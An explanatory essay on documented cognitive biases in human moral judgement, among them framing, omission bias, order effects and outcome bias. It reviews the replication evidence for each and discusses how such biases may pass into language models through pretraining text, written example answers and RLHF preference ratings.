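# Human biases in moral judgement and their transmission to trained AI systems

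## What a cognitive bias is and how human judgements train an AI system

People's moral judgements can shift with details that seem morally irrelevant, such as the wording of a question or the order in which cases are presented. Psychologists call such a shift a cognitive bias when it is consistently in one direction. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote and then from answers that people wrote or rated. This material probably contains the same biases, and a model may learn them. Evidence is needed to establish how often this happens and at what stage of training.

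Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. In an invented example, a childhood disease kills 100 out of a million unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent all of those deaths, but its side effects would kill 20. Approving it would mean 80 fewer deaths, but a health officer may still hesitate because the 20 deaths would result from her action and the 100 from her inaction. The strength of this bias varies from study to study.

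### Bias and noise

The term "cognitive bias" goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a small number of heuristics, or mental short cuts, which work well most of the time but sometimes produce "severe and systematic errors". For example, people judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some validity, because the farther objects in any one scene do look more blurred. But people overestimate distances on a hazy day, when every outline is blurred, and underestimate them on a very clear day. Two people looking at the same hill through haze are likely to make an error in the same direction, and to repeat it the next day if the haze stays.

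Tversky and Kahneman note that several of these errors persisted when experimenters rewarded correct answers, so wishful thinking does not explain them. People with statistical training avoid the elementary mistakes but make similar ones in subtler problems when they think intuitively. These findings suggest that paying raters well and choosing them carefully may not be enough to keep such errors out of AI training.

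In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise’* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use a bathroom scale to distinguish bias from noise, a different kind of error. A scale is biased if its readings are too high on average, and noisy if they vary when the same person steps on it several times in a row. Bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability, so a cheap scale can easily have both.

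Sibony and Sunstein, in a summary of their book *Noise*, describe bias as error that most people share and noise as error that they do not. Averaging reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a scale reads two kilograms heavy on average and its readings scatter by about one kilogram. The mean of a hundred independent readings will scatter by only about a tenth of a kilogram, but it will still be two kilograms too heavy. Similarly, if a hundred people judge the vaccine and each makes occasional mistakes, the mistakes largely cancel. If most of them lean towards inaction, asking a thousand more people only measures that bias more precisely. Developers train models on tens of thousands of pooled judgements, so shared bias is the more worrying kind of error.

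Bias is also harder to see than random error. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein ask the reader to imagine looking at a shooting target from behind, with the bullet holes visible and the bull's-eye hidden. The reader can easily see how scattered the shots are, but can't tell whether they cluster in the right place. Moral questions are mostly like this, because people disagree about what the right answer is, or whether there is one. The questions Tversky and Kahneman studied usually had right answers, or at least rules of probability to check the answers against.

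For moral judgement the definition has to do without a known right answer. A cognitive bias is then a systematic tendency of judgement to move in one direction because of something that should not affect it. Researchers look for one with a matched pair, two versions of a question that differ only in a feature that should not change the answer. One version might report that 999,980 of a million vaccinated children survive, against 999,900 of a million unvaccinated. The other would report 20 deaths against 100. The facts are identical. If people approve the vaccine more readily in one version, the description has moved their judgement, and nobody needs to know the correct verdict to see that. This is a framing effect. (One person who changes her mind once may only be noisy; it takes a steady shift over many judgements to show a bias.)

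Passing such a test proves less than failing it, because consistent judgements can still be biased. Tversky and Kahneman made a related point about probability. A gambler who expects tails after a run of heads can hold probabilities that are consistent with one another but conflict with his belief that earlier tosses do not affect the next one. Likewise, a person or a model might reject the vaccine under both descriptions because of omission bias. To test for that bias, a researcher has to hold the number of deaths constant and vary whether they result from acting or from not acting. Calling the resulting difference in judgement a bias assumes that this distinction should not matter, and some moral philosophers think it should.

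### Prejudice and disagreement about values

In everyday speech "bias" often means discrimination, for instance against women, and much writing on AI uses the word that way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured "bias" with two collections of test sentences about gender and other social stereotypes. Cognitive bias is a broader notion that includes errors in which nobody is treated worse because of their group, such as a judgement that shifts with the order of two questions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, removed the stereotyping examples from a test collection because those concerned social bias rather than cognitive bias.

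Cognitive bias is not completely separate from prejudice. One of the heuristics that Tversky and Kahneman described is judging by resemblance. In their example, people take Steve, a shy and tidy man, for a librarian because he fits the stereotype, although there are far more farmers than librarians. A shortcut like this can feed a prejudice, but the two faults differ. The mistake about Steve is to ignore how many farmers there are, and it would be a mistake even if librarians and farmers were treated equally.

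Disagreement about values is harder to separate from bias. One person may approve the vaccine because fewer children die, while another may hold, after long thought, that a state must not cause the deaths of healthy children to save others. Neither need be biased. Sibony and Sunstein imagine two judges who rank the same ten cases differently by severity because different defendants and offences strike them differently. They call this pattern noise and trace it to the judges' values, preferences and tastes. It counts as error in a court, since a sentence should not depend on which judge is sitting, but the case for calling it error is weaker in a collection of moral opinions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "unresolved normative disagreement" separately from annotator bias and adds that some tasks may have no single correct preference.

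One rough way to tell a bias from a value is to ask whether it survives reflection. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe biases as sometimes leading to decisions that people would not endorse on deeper reflection. A principle against killing may well survive such reflection, but a preference that flips when "20 die" is reworded as "999,980 survive" probably will not. This is a problem for AI training, which records people's first judgements and rarely includes deeper reflection.

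### One moral question on its way through training

A language model begins as a base model, which learns only to predict text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately. This writing includes discussion of vaccines in parents' forums, newspaper columns, medical guidance and ethics textbooks. Given the opening words "A vaccine that kills twenty children is", the model will favour continuations that are likely in human writing. Ouyang and colleagues stress that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

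The rest of their paper describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Laboratories have since varied the method, but its stages are still a good guide to how such models are trained. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on roughly 13,000 prompts with their answers. This stage is called instruction tuning. If the prompts included the vaccine question, one contractor would write one answer, perhaps a paragraph recommending approval with careful monitoring, and the model would learn to produce similar text.

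Next the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a rater ranks them. Suppose answer A approves the vaccine because it means 80 fewer deaths, and answer B rejects it because a health officer must not cause the death of a healthy child. The rater prefers B, and the data set records that B beat A. Shah and colleagues point out that a single comparison carries at most about one bit of information, however much thought went into it. The data set doesn't record whether the rater showed omission bias, applied a considered principle, or just found B better written.

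OpenAI gathered raters' rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, which then scored answers in place of the raters. A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that raters prefer one to the other.

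The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts that have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, mentions the penalty usually applied for moving too far from the model that instruction tuning produced. If the reward model has learned to score answers like B highly, the language model will produce more of them, including on moral questions that no rater saw, such as whether to divert a flood or switch off a ventilator. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons. Some instead use direct preference optimisation, which the same survey calls a standard alternative for models with publicly released weights. This method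 needs no reward model, but it still relies on raters' judgements because it trains the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Ouyang and colleagues say that this procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they do not claim that it captures "human values" in any broader sense.

Another AI model can take over part of the raters' work. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and its criticisms become training material. This reduces the amount of human labelling, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* observes that it makes the outcome depend on the quality of the principles. For example, a principle of preferring the answer that causes least harm leaves open whether the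 100 deaths from the disease count as harm that the officer causes. An AI judge will resolve this presumably with habits it acquired from human writing and earlier fine-tuning, so AI feedback still depends indirectly on human judgement. Human feedback can also contain AI judgement, because human workers increasingly hand such tasks to chatbots, as Casper and colleagues (2023) remark in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

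### Three routes for a human bias

People's biases could reach the finished model through the text, example answers or ratings used to train it. Horter and colleagues identify the same routes.

A model trained on text would pick up a bias from how often the text expresses it. If writers condemn officials more fiercely for deaths from a vaccine than for deaths from neglect, the model becomes more likely to produce condemnation of the vaccine. But the same text also contains careful opposing arguments and articles about omission bias, so it is hard to predict what a model will learn from it. Example answers are far fewer and come from far fewer people. If a contractor habitually writes "it would be safer to wait" in these answers, the model learns that habit by imitation.

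A rater can introduce bias without writing anything biased, simply by preferring one of two answers for a poor reason. Besides cognitive biases, Casper and colleagues list other causes of rater error, including lack of interest, fading attention and shortage of time. Shah and colleagues suggest that biases known from psychology, such as risk aversion and a tendency to agree with whatever someone proposes, could also affect raters, but they do not measure them. A risk-averse rater who reads answers A and B late in a shift might well pick the one that keeps the officer from taking part in any wrongdoing.

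Where developers use written principles, these can influence a model through both example answers and ratings. They shape the examples when a model revises its own answers to fit the principles and then trains on the revisions, and they shape the ratings when an AI judge uses them to compare answers. Correcting a bias depends on knowing how it entered the model, since better-rested raters, for example, won't remove a bias that the model had already picked up from its training text.

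### Four possible results

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 per cent of people approve the vaccine when they read about survivors and 60 per cent when they read about deaths, a framing effect of 20 percentage points. A model that answers the same matched pair many times could copy the bias, with a gap of about 20 points, or amplify it, with a gap of 40 points. It could lack the bias and approve equally often under both descriptions. It could also show a bias that people do not have, changing its verdict because of a feature that does not affect human judgements.

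A model that accurately predicts human text would be expected to copy human biases, but amplifying them takes something more, plausibly reinforcement learning. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer that rejects the vaccine, and that omission bias accounts for the majority. A model that imitated the raters would reject the vaccine in 60 per cent of its answers, but a model trained to produce higher-scoring answers would tend to reject it nearly every time, unless the penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this.

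There are also reasons to expect language models to lack some human biases. Horter and colleagues argue that people use heuristics to save time, and that a language model does not have the same limits on time and resources. The argument is suggestive at best, since a model trained on hurried human judgements could reproduce their biases even without those limits. And a model that answers one well-known dilemma without bias may have learned the textbook answer from its training data, which is a reason to test it with new wordings.

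Reward models tend to favour longer answers, and this could be a bias that human raters don't share. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters may be rewarding informative answers, which happen to be longer, while the reward model learns to reward length itself. A padded rejection of the vaccine would then score higher than a concise approval because of its length, which no rater meant to reward. But they also allow that raters may like length for its own sake, in which case the model would have copied the bias from them.

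To sort a model into one of these four results, researchers have to compare it with people, and they have to choose which people. The general public, the people who wrote the training text and the 40 contractors who served as raters may each show a different gap, so a model could amplify its raters' bias and still look less biased than the public. Even an exact match with people doesn't show that the model learned the bias from them. A developer might train a model never to recommend anything that could injure a child. That model would reject the vaccine, and to an outside tester this would look just like omission bias learned from people.

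## Experiments on people: biases found in moral judgement

To tell whether a model has copied a human bias, a tester needs to know whether people have that bias and how large it is. Psychologists have mostly measured moral biases with vignettes, which are short invented cases that participants judge. Some of the effects they reported have held up in larger studies, but others have shrunk, and two famous ones may be close to zero.

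Researchers use matched pairs in two ways. In a between-subjects design, each group judges a different version and researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, everyone judges both versions, so participants can see what has changed. To compare studies that used different scales, researchers calculate Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. At d = 0.5, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other group about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

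### Framing: lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked students to imagine that an unusual disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts, and to choose between two programmes. In one version, programme A will save 200 people, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under C, 400 people will die, and under D there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. A and C have the same outcome, but 72 per cent of the students given the first version chose A, and 22 per cent of those given the second chose C.

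Later studies found the same pattern, but a weaker effect. In the Many Labs replication project, Klein and colleagues (2014) gave the problem to 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 people and found a d of about 0.6, roughly half the original effect. They reported the results from every sample, so selective publication can't have inflated the figure.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, asked whether the framing effect extends beyond the disease problem to moral judgements in general. They screened 3,613 articles and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The average effect in the between-subjects experiments was d = 0.50. Its size did not depend significantly on whether the participants were students, whether they answered online or whether lives were at stake in the scenario. The original disease problem produced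 a somewhat larger effect (0.55) than the other scenarios did on average (0.46).

An average of published studies will be too high if weak results tend to stay unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues plotted each result against the precision of its study, they found few small studies with weak effects and a cluster of results near the usual threshold for statistical significance. They then added 93 hypothetical missing results to make the plot symmetrical, and the estimate fell to 0.22. That figure depends on the assumption that the missing studies mirror the published ones. For the disease problem, the Many Labs result is a good reason to prefer the higher figure. The effect in other moral cases is less certain because, despite the size of the meta-analysis, few of its results concern them. Of the 243 effect sizes that the researchers sorted by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem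 or a modified version of it, such as one with different numbers or another catastrophe.

It is also unclear how many people the wording affects. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, disputed the philosopher Joshua May's claim that framing changes only a minority of moral judgements, and those only slightly. Suppose 60 per cent of one group approve a policy under one description and 40 per cent of a similar group approve it under another. The wording may have affected more than 20 per cent of people, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. An average effect of 0.50 could likewise come from large shifts in a few people or small shifts in most. Within-subjects studies could settle this, but only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis used that design.

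### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested 57 students for omission bias with a story about John, a club tennis player facing the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing, although a warning would have stopped him. In both endings, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins. Of the 57 students, 37 (65 per cent) judged John's silence less immoral than his recommendation, and only one thought the reverse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and an innocent driver is fined either way. The silence was judged less harshly than the lie by 68 per cent of students,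 and more harshly by none.

Haste is unlikely to explain the result, because the students saw the endings side by side, worked at their own pace for an hourly wage and wrote out their reasons. Many explained that John's silence did not cause the stomach ache, or caused it less. The students may also have taken a recommendation as evidence of a worse intention. To test this, Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Nearly all of the 36 people who read it agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Across this story and a similar version of the witness story, about a third of those who saw no difference in intention still judged the act worse in at least one case.

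People might also react more strongly to actions than to omissions, giving extra praise to good actions as well as extra blame to bad ones. A third experiment tested this with a runaway train that a mechanic can switch between two tracks, with two men working at the end of one and three at the end of the other. Of the 32 people who gave usable rankings, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards the three men than to let it run towards them, and nobody thought the opposite. Some gave the mechanic extra credit for switching it towards the two men, but about as many marked him down for it. One participant objected that by switching, the mechanic "chooses who would die".

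Comparing two endings side by side may encourage people to find a difference between them. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 online participants, each of whom read only one ending of each story. Participants rated harmful acts as more immoral than harmful omissions (d = 0.45 for the tennis story and 0.47 for the witness story). However, they also thought the acts were more intentional (d = 0.28 and 0.58), so some of the extra blame may come from a reasonable guess about what John or the witness meant to do. The side-by-side experiments largely rule out that explanation, and the replication shows that the effect doesn't depend on seeing both endings.

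People show less omission bias when they decide what to do than when they blame someone else. Spranca and colleagues asked 48 participants to rate the options for a patient with an infection that has a 20 per cent chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but has a 15 per cent chance of causing brain damage itself. Participants rated doing nothing above treatment in 13 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the two risks, participants rated treatment, now the more dangerous option, above doing nothing in only 2 per cent. Participants were therefore biased towards inaction, but the great majority of their ratings did not favour the more harmful option.

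People were much more reluctant when the same question was about vaccines. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but has fatal side effects. The students had to name the highest death rate from the vaccine that a government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Any figure below 10 would save lives overall, yet 23 per cent would tolerate no deaths at all, 57 per cent named a figure between 1 and 8, and only 9 per cent went higher. When the students were told that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47 per cent accepted a death rate of 9.

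In a later experiment, 40 students stated how many children in 100,000 would have to die of flu before they would vaccinate their own child. The average answer was 2,584 for a vaccine that kills 10 in 100,000, and 10,693 for one that kills 1,000. These averages are hard to interpret because a few very large answers can greatly raise a mean. Ritov and Baron write that most participants in their studies showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where so few accepted the highest risks.

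In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) thought earlier questionnaires had created a misleading impression that many people opposed vaccination. They asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the disease and the vaccine carried balanced risks, and a clear majority of each group said yes. The choices seemed to follow the regret people expected to feel if things went badly, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few participants mentioned acting or not acting as a reason.

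*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, found an average omission bias of 0.45, measured by Hedges' g, which is similar to d. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, and it remained after most corrections for publication bias. The evidence for omission bias is therefore fairly good for blame but much weaker for people's own choices. The bias may not be universal, since Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) found that people in a rural Mayan community did not judge harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions.

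### The order of cases

Moral judgements can also depend on which case a person considers first. Researchers often test this with the trolley problem. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes two versions. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. Many people see nothing wrong with this. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path, which most people condemn. People who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly, but reading Switch first has much less effect on how people judge Push.

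Professional philosophers also show order effects, even though many of them have taught these cases for years. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared them with two other groups, using cases about whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, whether acting is worse than not acting, and whether blame should depend on luck. The order effects were similar in size across all three groups. The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. A philosopher who appeared to be applying a settled principle to Push and Switch may partly have been choosing the principle to fit the answers already given.

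A second study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), tested philosophers on both the trolley problem and a version of the disease problem. Order and wording affected the philosophers no less than they did academics from other fields. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effects. Being familiar with the cases or having a stable opinion about them did not reduce them either.

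If a bias is a judgement that people would withdraw on reflection, removing this one evidently takes more than a short pause. Longer reflection might remove it, and a philosopher who saw both orders side by side would probably notice the inconsistency. Both sets of evidence about philosophers come from the same two researchers. Order effects in the general public have broader support, and McDonald and colleagues trace them through several studies back to Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996).

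### Numbers of victims and sums of money

Unlike the disease problem, which changes the description and keeps the numbers the same, experiments on neglect of scale change the number of victims to see whether people respond. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups how much they would pay for nets to keep migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so the group told about 200,000 birds offered 10% more than the group told about 2,000.

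Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade explained the result in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999). On their account, people who hear the question picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. The picture distresses them, and they express the strength of that feeling in dollars. They picture the same thing for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so the number of birds has little influence on the dollar amount.

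The survey's wording allows another explanation. It also described the deaths as shares of the bird population ("much less than 1 per cent", "less than 1 per cent" and "about 2 per cent"), and someone who cared about the survival of the species could reasonably treat all three as minor. Richard Carson (1997) reviewed other surveys of this kind and found that payments rose at least somewhat with quantity in most of them. Offers often seem to rise far more slowly than the number of victims, but offers that hardly rise at all are an extreme case. People also tend to be more sensitive to quantity when they can compare two quantities directly. Omission bias, by contrast, persisted when Spranca's students compared the two endings.

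People also have difficulty expressing a moral judgement as an amount of money. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, studied punitive damages, which American juries can impose on top of compensation to punish a defendant. About 900 Texans eligible for jury service read cases in which a company's product had injured someone. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely the company should be punished, both on scales from 0 to 6. A third group set an award in dollars.

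People agreed closely about outrage and punishment, and men and women, rich and poor, put the cases in much the same order, but they did not agree about dollar awards. The researchers combined the answers into simulated juries of twelve and checked how well one jury's judgements predicted another's. The correlation was nearly 0.9 for the two rating scales but only about 0.4 for dollar awards, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be none. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a scale from 0 to 6 has fixed ends, while the dollar scale has no upper limit and no agreed meaning for a moderate award. Two jurors who are equally angry may therefore choose $50,000 and $5 million.

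The variation in jurors' awards is mostly noise, since jurors with the same moral opinion differ in both directions when they choose an amount of money. Larger juries would reduce this noise, although a few extreme awards can dominate an average. The study also shows that the choice of scale can affect how consistent moral judgement appears, because the same population looked consistent on one scale and erratic on another.

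### Outcomes and side effects

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge the quality of a decision separately from its outcome. In one case, a surgeon had to decide whether to perform a risky heart operation. Participants knew the patient's condition, the chance that he would die in surgery, and that the surgeon had the same information. The patient recovered in one version and died in the other. Across five studies of medical decisions and gambles, undergraduates rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well, though most said, when asked, that the outcome should not count.

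The effect has replicated, but its size varies. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of the five studies with 692 participants, showing each person only one outcome, and found a d of nearly 0.8, compared with about 0.2 in the original. One likely reason is that the original participants saw both outcomes and could correct themselves. Spranca and colleagues presented the good and bad outcomes of the tennis and witness stories side by side, and only 9 of their 57 students judged the actor more harshly when the harm occurred. Jamison and colleagues replicated the study with participants who read only one ending of each story. The outcome clearly affected how immoral participants judged the witness to be (0.40), but had little effect on their judgement of the tennis player (0.11).

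Moral views also influence what people believe about someone's state of mind. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) had 78 people in a Manhattan park each read one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit, and the programme goes ahead. Of the people who read this version, 82 per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. In the second version, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent to that. Only 23 per cent of those who read it said that he helped the environment intentionally.

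This is the side-effect effect, one of the largest and most reliable findings in moral psychology. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with several thousand people in many countries and found an effect size (d) of about 1.75, larger than in Knobe's own data. The replication establishes how people use the word "intentionally" but cannot explain why they use it that way. Some philosophers think the concept of acting intentionally includes a moral element, in which case the answers are not mistaken.

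### The identifiable victim and the bad smell

The two remaining effects are well publicized but have done badly in later research. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to help one named person than to help many anonymous people. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid participants five dollars for an unrelated survey and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and gave $2.83 on average. Others read statistics about millions of people facing hunger in Africa and gave $1.17. When the researchers explained the effect to people beforehand, donations to Rokia fell somewhat and donations in response to the statistics hardly rose, so any gain in consistency seemed to come from people giving less.

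Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the study with about 1,000 people and found almost no difference between the two appeals. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) had already found an average correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1. An identified victim may still attract more money in some conditions, such as when the appeal shows a photograph of a single child in great poverty, but the general effect is far weaker than the original result with Rokia's story suggested.

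Incidental disgust is disgust unrelated to the case being judged. Experimenters have induced it with foul smells or bitter drinks and then asked people to judge somebody's conduct, expecting harsher verdicts. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, collected 50 studies, including unpublished ones. The average effect was d = 0.11, or −0.01 after correction for publication bias. They regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the studies had flaws that could produce the effect by other means.

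Publication bias affects the research on both framing and disgust. Correcting for it cut the framing effect by more than half and eliminated the disgust effect. A model that shows neither effect has not necessarily avoided a human bias, because there may have been little bias for it to learn.

### Size and strength of the effects

The table gives each effect size in the researchers' units. Values of d are only roughly comparable across rows because the study designs differ, and dollar amounts and percentages are not comparable with d.

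| Effect | Typical test | Typical size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | The same programmes described by lives saved or by lives lost | d = 0.50 in published studies, 0.22 after correction | Strong for the disease problem and its variants, limited for other moral cases |
| Omission bias | The same harm caused by an act or by a failure to act | About 0.45 overall; stronger for blame than for decisions | Fairly good for blame, disputed for vaccination |
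| Order effect | The same cases in two different orders | Similar in philosophers and other people; no pooled estimate | Good for trolley cases, little tested elsewhere among philosophers |
| Neglect of scale | Payment to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds | $80, $78 and $88 | Good for a weak response to numbers, poor for no response |
| Outcome bias | The same decision with a good or a bad result | d from about 0.1 to 0.8 | Good, but the size depends on the case and design |
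| Side-effect effect | An indifferent chairman harms or helps the environment | 82 against 23 per cent; d about 1.75 in replication | Very strong as a finding about language |
| Erratic dollar awards | Simulated juries judge the same cases | Correlation nearly 0.9 for ratings, about 0.4 for dollars | One large study; mainly noise |
| Identifiable victim effect | Donations for one named child or for many people | $2.83 against $1.17 originally, about zero in replication | Weak |
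| Incidental disgust | Judgements made near a foul smell or after a bitter drink | d = 0.11, or −0.01 after correction | Very weak |

### From vignettes to real conduct

In a vignette such as the disease problem, the options have exactly the effects described and nobody suffers from a wrong answer. A real health official has to work with disputed estimates, colleagues who object and the prospect of an inquiry, any of which could strengthen or weaken a bias. For example, someone who might be sued over a vaccine has a practical reason to prefer inaction that the students in Philadelphia did not have.

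Researchers have also looked for omission bias outside the laboratory, in parents' decisions about vaccination. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) sent 200 questionnaires to subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and asked whether they had vaccinated their own children. Jamison and colleagues count the results as evidence that the laboratory findings extend to real decisions. But these parents had been reading arguments about the vaccine, so they were hardly typical. The more recent *When taking action means accepting responsibility* found that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and trusted medical providers less. The direction of influence is uncertain, because distrust of doctors may itself make parents feel more responsible for a vaccine's side effects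 than for a disease.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared real and imagined choices in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They told students that a machine was about to give a painful electric shock to five mice in a cage, and that pressing a button would redirect the shock to a single mouse in another cage. The mice were real, but the machine never delivered a shock. Of the students who faced this choice, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of a separate group who only imagined it said they would. The students' earlier answers to a set of written dilemmas did not predict who would press the button.

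## Which of these effects are moral errors

Most people guess that four pages of a novel contain more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the second-to-last letter. This is an error, as a count would confirm, because every word ending in "ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter. An experiment can show that people judge John differently for recommending the peppery dressing than for keeping quiet while Lendl ordered it, but neither an experiment nor a count can settle whether recommending it was worse. The answer matters for AI training because a developer who removes an error from a model improves it, while one who removes a defensible moral view only replaces it with another.

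### Rules of thumb that misfire

Sunstein (2005), in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, claimed that people use heuristics in moral judgement too, and that these produce errors. He also claimed that we can recognise the errors without first agreeing on a contentious moral view. A moral heuristic in his sense is a simple rule, such as "do not knowingly cause a death", that works well in ordinary life. It leads to errors when people apply it to cases where the reasons for it are absent.

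Suppose company A knows that its product will kill ten of its ten million customers, and sells it anyway because removing the danger would cost $100 million. Company B, which also has ten million customers, knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Both should expect ten deaths. Sunstein predicted, without collecting data, that people would punish company A more severely, because it is described as knowing about deaths and company B as knowing about a risk.

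Sunstein had data for a second example, from Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003), who asked people to choose between two cars. In a serious crash, drivers of one car had a 2 per cent chance of dying. Drivers of the other had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car and so accepted almost twice the risk, although people offered a plain choice between 2 per cent and 1.01 per cent chose the lower risk. Sunstein thinks they were applying a rule against rewarding betrayal to a device that cannot betray anyone. Koehler and Gershoff disagreed, replying that an airbag that kills may also destroy a family's trust in car makers and safety agencies, and that people may reasonably accept some extra risk to avoid that.

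Sunstein needs a standard to call any of this an error. He proposed "weak consequentialism", the view that the consequences of laws and policies matter, other things being equal, perhaps alongside rights. Adler argued in *Cognitivism, controversy, and moral heuristics* (2005), a commentary published with Sunstein's article, that this standard is less neutral than it looks. If it means only that consequences count for something, a person can accept it and still hold that a company must never knowingly let its customers die. Sunstein's examples are mistakes only if consequences matter enough to override such principles, which many moral theories deny. Adler accepts this stronger version and adds that being controversial does not make it false.

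Jonathan Baron, who helped to run the tennis and vaccine experiments, thought Sunstein was too cautious. He wanted to measure people's judgements against utilitarianism, the theory that the right choice is the one that produces the most total well-being, even though most people reject it. He argued that intuition can't be the standard for testing whether intuitions are any good. Philosophers often object to utilitarianism with cases such as a sheriff who frames an innocent man to stop a mob from killing several others. Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, argued that if our horror at the sheriff comes from a rule of thumb applied outside its proper range, it is poor evidence against the theory. But this argument needs an independent reason to think that the rule fails in the sheriff's case, and Sunstein had already noted that opponents can use the same argument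 against utilitarianism by calling it a heuristic that usually works but sometimes goes badly wrong.

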